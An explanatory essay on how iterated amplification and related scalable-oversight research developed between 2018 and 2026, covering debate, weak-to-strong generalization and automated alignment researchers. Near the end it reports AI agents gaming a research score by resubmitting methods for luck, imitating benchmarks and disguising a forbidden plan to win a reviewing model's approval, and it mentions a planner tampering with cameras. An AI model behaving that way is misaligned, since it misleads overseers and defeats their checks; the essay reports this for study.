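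Another reader was more pessimistic. A system trained to imitate people can reason only about what a person would conclude after thinking for some time, whereas a system with a simple goal can use everything it knows to pursue that goal. The reader suspected that safety always reduces performance somewhat, so any way of getting the system to use its hidden knowledge would either create a new weakness or reduce performance in another way. The reader hoped for a period in which safe and very capable systems exist and dangerous ones don't, which would give people time to build defenses.

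Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, found the idea of inaccessible information important but deceptively hard to reason about. He often imagined solving the problem by approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time, which assumes that human reasoning stays reliable over long periods. If it does, he thought, AI systems would probably inherit that reliability, and the main danger would be that they reason well in pursuit of a goal people don't share.

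## How the agenda's standing changed from 2018 to 2026

Five years after writing those comments, Shah was the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches very skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks. In 2020 Christiano had called iterated amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up". The 2025 plan describes it in two sentences, in a paragraph on "other recursive AI assistance".

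The 2018 proposal for iterated amplification combined a full training procedure with the aim of judging work beyond human ability, and suggested that this could extend to long-run consequences. The name is clearly less used now, but more organizations share the aim than in 2018, and developers use parts of the procedure under other names. No laboratory appears to have used the full procedure to judge long-run outcomes.

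### The original groups move on

Iterated amplification was one of three related proposals from 2018. Amplification and debate came from OpenAI, and researchers at DeepMind proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which people train helper models on simpler tasks and then use them to help judge harder ones. By December 2020, researchers were combining amplification with other ideas. Hubinger noted that many of the 11 proposals in his overview used its basic framework. Even the most straightforward version on his list added periodic inspections of the model by the amplified overseer during training.

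Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. That December, ARC published its first technical report, on eliciting latent knowledge, which included the example of the planner that tampers with cameras. ARC was looking for a way to train a model to report what it knows even when the overseer can't check its answers, whereas amplification tries to make the overseer better informed. ARC later worked on mathematical explanations of a network's behavior that could predict when an unfamiliar input will make the network do something extreme. In 2024 Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, as its head of AI safety.

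His move followed from the doubts he had published in 2020. It shows where he thought the hardest problem was, but it isn't additional evidence that amplification fails.

After inconclusive experiments with film reviews, Ought turned to Elicit, its research assistant, which became a separate company in 2023. Ought kept using decomposition in Elicit, but without the repeated distillation.

OpenAI returned to the larger aim in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year goal. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align much more capable systems. The plan included using AI to help people evaluate other AI.

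The team's best-known result, from December 2023, used a different approach, *weak-to-strong generalization*. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, including the mistakes, and test whether the strong model outperforms the weaker one. Shah and colleagues discuss this as a way to sidestep better human oversight, because researchers accept a flawed training signal and hope the model will generalize well from it.

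Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike said publicly that the company had put new products ahead of safety. He was criticizing its priorities, so the team's end is little evidence of whether any of its methods would have worked. Leike went to Anthropic, where he took up similar research.

### An entry that is no longer there

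The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety is an annual list of research agendas with their supporters, critics and recent publications. The 2025 edition has an entry for debate but none for iterated amplification. One of the closest entries, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), describes the goal as keeping stronger systems aligned "by amplifying weak oversight and quantifying where it breaks". It estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 people work on this full time. Two of the four publications it lists are the studies by Engels, Baek and colleagues on oversight games and by Goel, Strüber and colleagues on the similarity of AI judges.

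The review's entry on "iterative alignment" covers the ordinary work of adjusting a model by optimizing its outputs, and is not a successor to iterated amplification despite the similar name. The review lists more than 500 staff for this work, using "staff" loosely.

These numbers are rough, since the editors spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The missing entry is good evidence that few researchers now describe their work as iterated amplification. It is weaker evidence that few still do such work, because a team at a company could be splitting evaluations into subquestions without publishing anything or using the old name.

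The names that replaced it are also less precise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses "scalable oversight" for the whole problem of aligning models smarter than people. Others use the term only for methods that improve the overseer's judgment, such as amplification and debate. Under the broad meaning, weak-to-strong generalization counts as scalable oversight, although it does not improve the overseer's judgment. A laboratory can therefore work on scalable oversight without using any part of the 2018 procedure.

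### Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

Shah and colleagues use a term of their own, *amplified oversight*, and define it by its result. People should be able to give feedback on an AI system's output that is as good as they could give if they

- understood all the reasons why the system produced that output, and
- had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision.

The first condition is informed oversight, restricted to one output at a time. The second is close to the enlightened judgment that Christiano hoped HCH would make precise. The definition doesn't mention a tree of people or a model that learns to replace it, so any method that produced such feedback would qualify.

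The plan puts the most effort into debate. In one example, an AI system drafts a contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second system could point to a few faulty lines, which a person could judge quickly. Shah and colleagues prefer debate because theorists can study some of its properties before superhuman systems exist, and because language models now make experiments possible. The difficulty they mention for amplification is that a person has to combine the subanswers, at least initially.

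Their review found mixed results from experiments on debate. Many of these experiments used a reading test in which the debaters had seen a text and the judge had not. Some found that debate helped the judge and others didn't. In a broader set of tasks, when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly improve on asking the weaker judge directly. Training debaters by having them argue against themselves improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%. Debate's higher standing therefore rests more on theory than on evidence that it improves judgments.

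Some steps of the 2018 procedure reappear elsewhere in the plan. Amplified oversight would take too many resources to apply to every action, so an AI judge that needs fewer resources would handle most cases and refer the uncertain ones for further help. This resembles distillation, except that the judge must also identify which cases to refer. The plan also suggests using an aligned generation of AI to judge the next.

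Like informed oversight, the definition doesn't require the overseer to foresee what the system itself could not. Shah and colleagues classify harm that a system causes without knowing it as a "mistake". In their example, an AI running a power grid burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Their plan doesn't cover mistakes, because they expect testing, staged deployment and other ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely.

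The plan describes one application that resembles the transit comparison. AI systems would debate designs for a new carbon capture technology, and scientists would judge which was the most promising. Shah and colleagues present this as an ambitious future possibility and report no experiment on it. They also list short-sightedness among the human biases that could distort a rater's judgment, and suggest that researchers might learn a model of such biases and correct for them.

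### Britain's institute and Anthropic's list

The British government's AI Security Institute funds research on oversight and does its own. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose partners included its Canadian counterpart, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund invites proposals from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate at OpenAI and now works at the institute, helped develop the prover-estimator protocol.

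In 2026 Irving and three colleagues at the institute examined whether these methods could support a decision to release a new AI system. Their paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, says it is unclear whether iterated amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling works on tasks that have no clear standard and that people systematically misjudge. Experts would probably disagree about some of the smaller pieces, and existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related.

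The paper imagines ten studies, each giving some evidence that a new system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. All ten might rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. With some invented numbers, suppose that a safe system would pass every study and an unsafe one would pass each with a probability of 50%. Starting from even odds, ten passes leave a chance of about 0.1% that the system is unsafe. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case an unsafe system would pass all ten. The probability that an unsafe system passes everything is then

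0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.20,

and the chance that the system is unsafe after ten passes is 0.20/(1 + 0.20), or about 17%. Each study can be correct on its own terms, but an overseer who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

The paper proposes testing oversight methods where someone already knows the answer, either on tasks that experts can judge and beginners can't, or on research projects completed after a model's training cutoff. It also suggests that an AI could replace a large body of research with a few new studies, chosen so that a reader could predict the conclusions of the whole. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer related errors to untangle. The aim is to make the evidence small enough for people to understand, rather than to add more component judgments.

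Anthropic also treats the problem as open. Its *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* is a guide for researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI but struggle to find useful technical work to do now. One of its topics is recursive oversight, the family of methods that includes amplification and debate. So the company thinks the approach is worth pursuing but still needs research.

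### Are reasoning models a form of iterated amplification?

Iterated amplification may still be in use, though few people call it that. Since late 2024, developers have released *reasoning models*, language models that write out long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that training models on the results of their own longer deliberation is a form of iterated amplification. A model that thinks for an hour often does better than the same model answering at once. Developers can train it to reach those better answers sooner, let the improved model think for an hour, and repeat. The extra thinking time replaces the copies that help H.

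Zelikman and colleagues proposed an early, simple version of this loop, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in 2022. A model writes out its reasoning on a set of questions, and the trainers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers and train the model on it. The improved model then tries the questions again.

| | Iterated amplification in 2018 | Reasoning models with checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| What improves on the model's immediate answer | H, helped by copies of X | Longer reasoning or more attempts |
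| Who divides the question | H, and later H′ | The model, if anyone does |
| What each step can see | Usually one subquestion and its answer | Usually everything written so far |
| What the model learns | To go straight to the answer | Often to reason better at length |
| What makes an answer count as good | The way H combines the subanswers | An answer key, a proof checker or a set of tests |

The last row is the most important. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in 30% of its attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 40%. Eight attempts will include a correct one about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94). Trainers with an answer key can pick out a correct attempt and train on it, which makes the correct answer more common. Trainers without a key might sample a hundred attempts and keep the most common answer. That will usually be the 40% wrong answer, and training on it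 will make it more common.

In the 2018 puzzles, the loop worked without an answer key because H already had correct rules for dividing each problem. Reasoning models mostly don't need such rules because the check on the final answer corrects them. Shah and colleagues likewise say that when a program can verify the desired behavior, trainers can use that verification as the reward, as the Self-Taught Reasoner does. Their oversight methods are for the remaining cases.

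Ord's comparison therefore seems right about the structure of the training loop. The rapid progress of reasoning models is also better evidence than the 2018 puzzles that such loops can make a system much more capable. But it isn't evidence that many small judgments can replace an answer key, and an overseer comparing two transit systems doesn't have one.

Ability learned on checkable tasks might still carry over to other tasks. Models trained mainly on mathematics and programming perform well on some tasks without a clear standard, such as writing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* doubts that this is evidence of wider transfer, because people can reliably tell good writing from bad and so can train models on it directly. A closer test would be to train a model on a checkable substitute and then examine it on the real task. For example, developers could train a model to predict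 the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones, but they would need someone who could recognize a better test to know whether this had worked.

When developers train reasoning models with rubrics instead of answer keys, the models become more like the 2018 proposal because the training signal again comes from many small judgments. They also become vulnerable to whatever the rubric leaves out.

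### Automated researchers with measurable targets

The Superalignment team's idea of an automated alignment researcher has advanced further than amplification has. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported that AI agents at Anthropic outperformed human researchers on the weak-to-strong problem. The agents tried to increase a number called the performance gap recovered:

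(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − weak teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the strong model 90% when it trains on correct answers, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. Calculating this score requires correct answers, even though the agents were working on oversight without them.

A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and the invention of facts. For each behavior, some agents first surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result, and submitted the code to another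 model for approval. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and posted the result for the other four to read.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance each method closed on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scored zero. This prevents agents from neglecting any of the scored benchmarks. Agents could still neglect something those benchmarks didn't cover, so the researchers also tested the results on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

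The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten behaviors. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the untrained models in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. When agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalize. This failure directly illustrates the trouble with proxies, and suggests that using several different proxies can reduce it.

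The agents also did better than people, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and could not revise it after seeing a result. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the optimizer's curse inflates the agents' figure somewhat, because it was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

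Chen and colleagues chose these behaviors partly because public benchmarks exist for them, and contrasted them with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, where success is hard to judge. Anthropic's blog presents the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result more accurately.

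Even with measurable targets, some agents tried to exploit the score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating.

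One part of the study comes closer to using each generation of AI to train the next. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after full alignment training. Here too, an automated test decided which attempts to keep. Sonnet 5 did not divide a hard judgment into easier ones, and nobody trained it to match an assisted overseer.

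Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an AI system has worked for several days, because agents could try far fewer ideas. They propose looking for early measures that are easy to obtain and that predict the results of long experiments. This is the surrogate problem again, but at this scale researchers can solve it by running some of the long experiments to the end and checking which early measures predicted the results.
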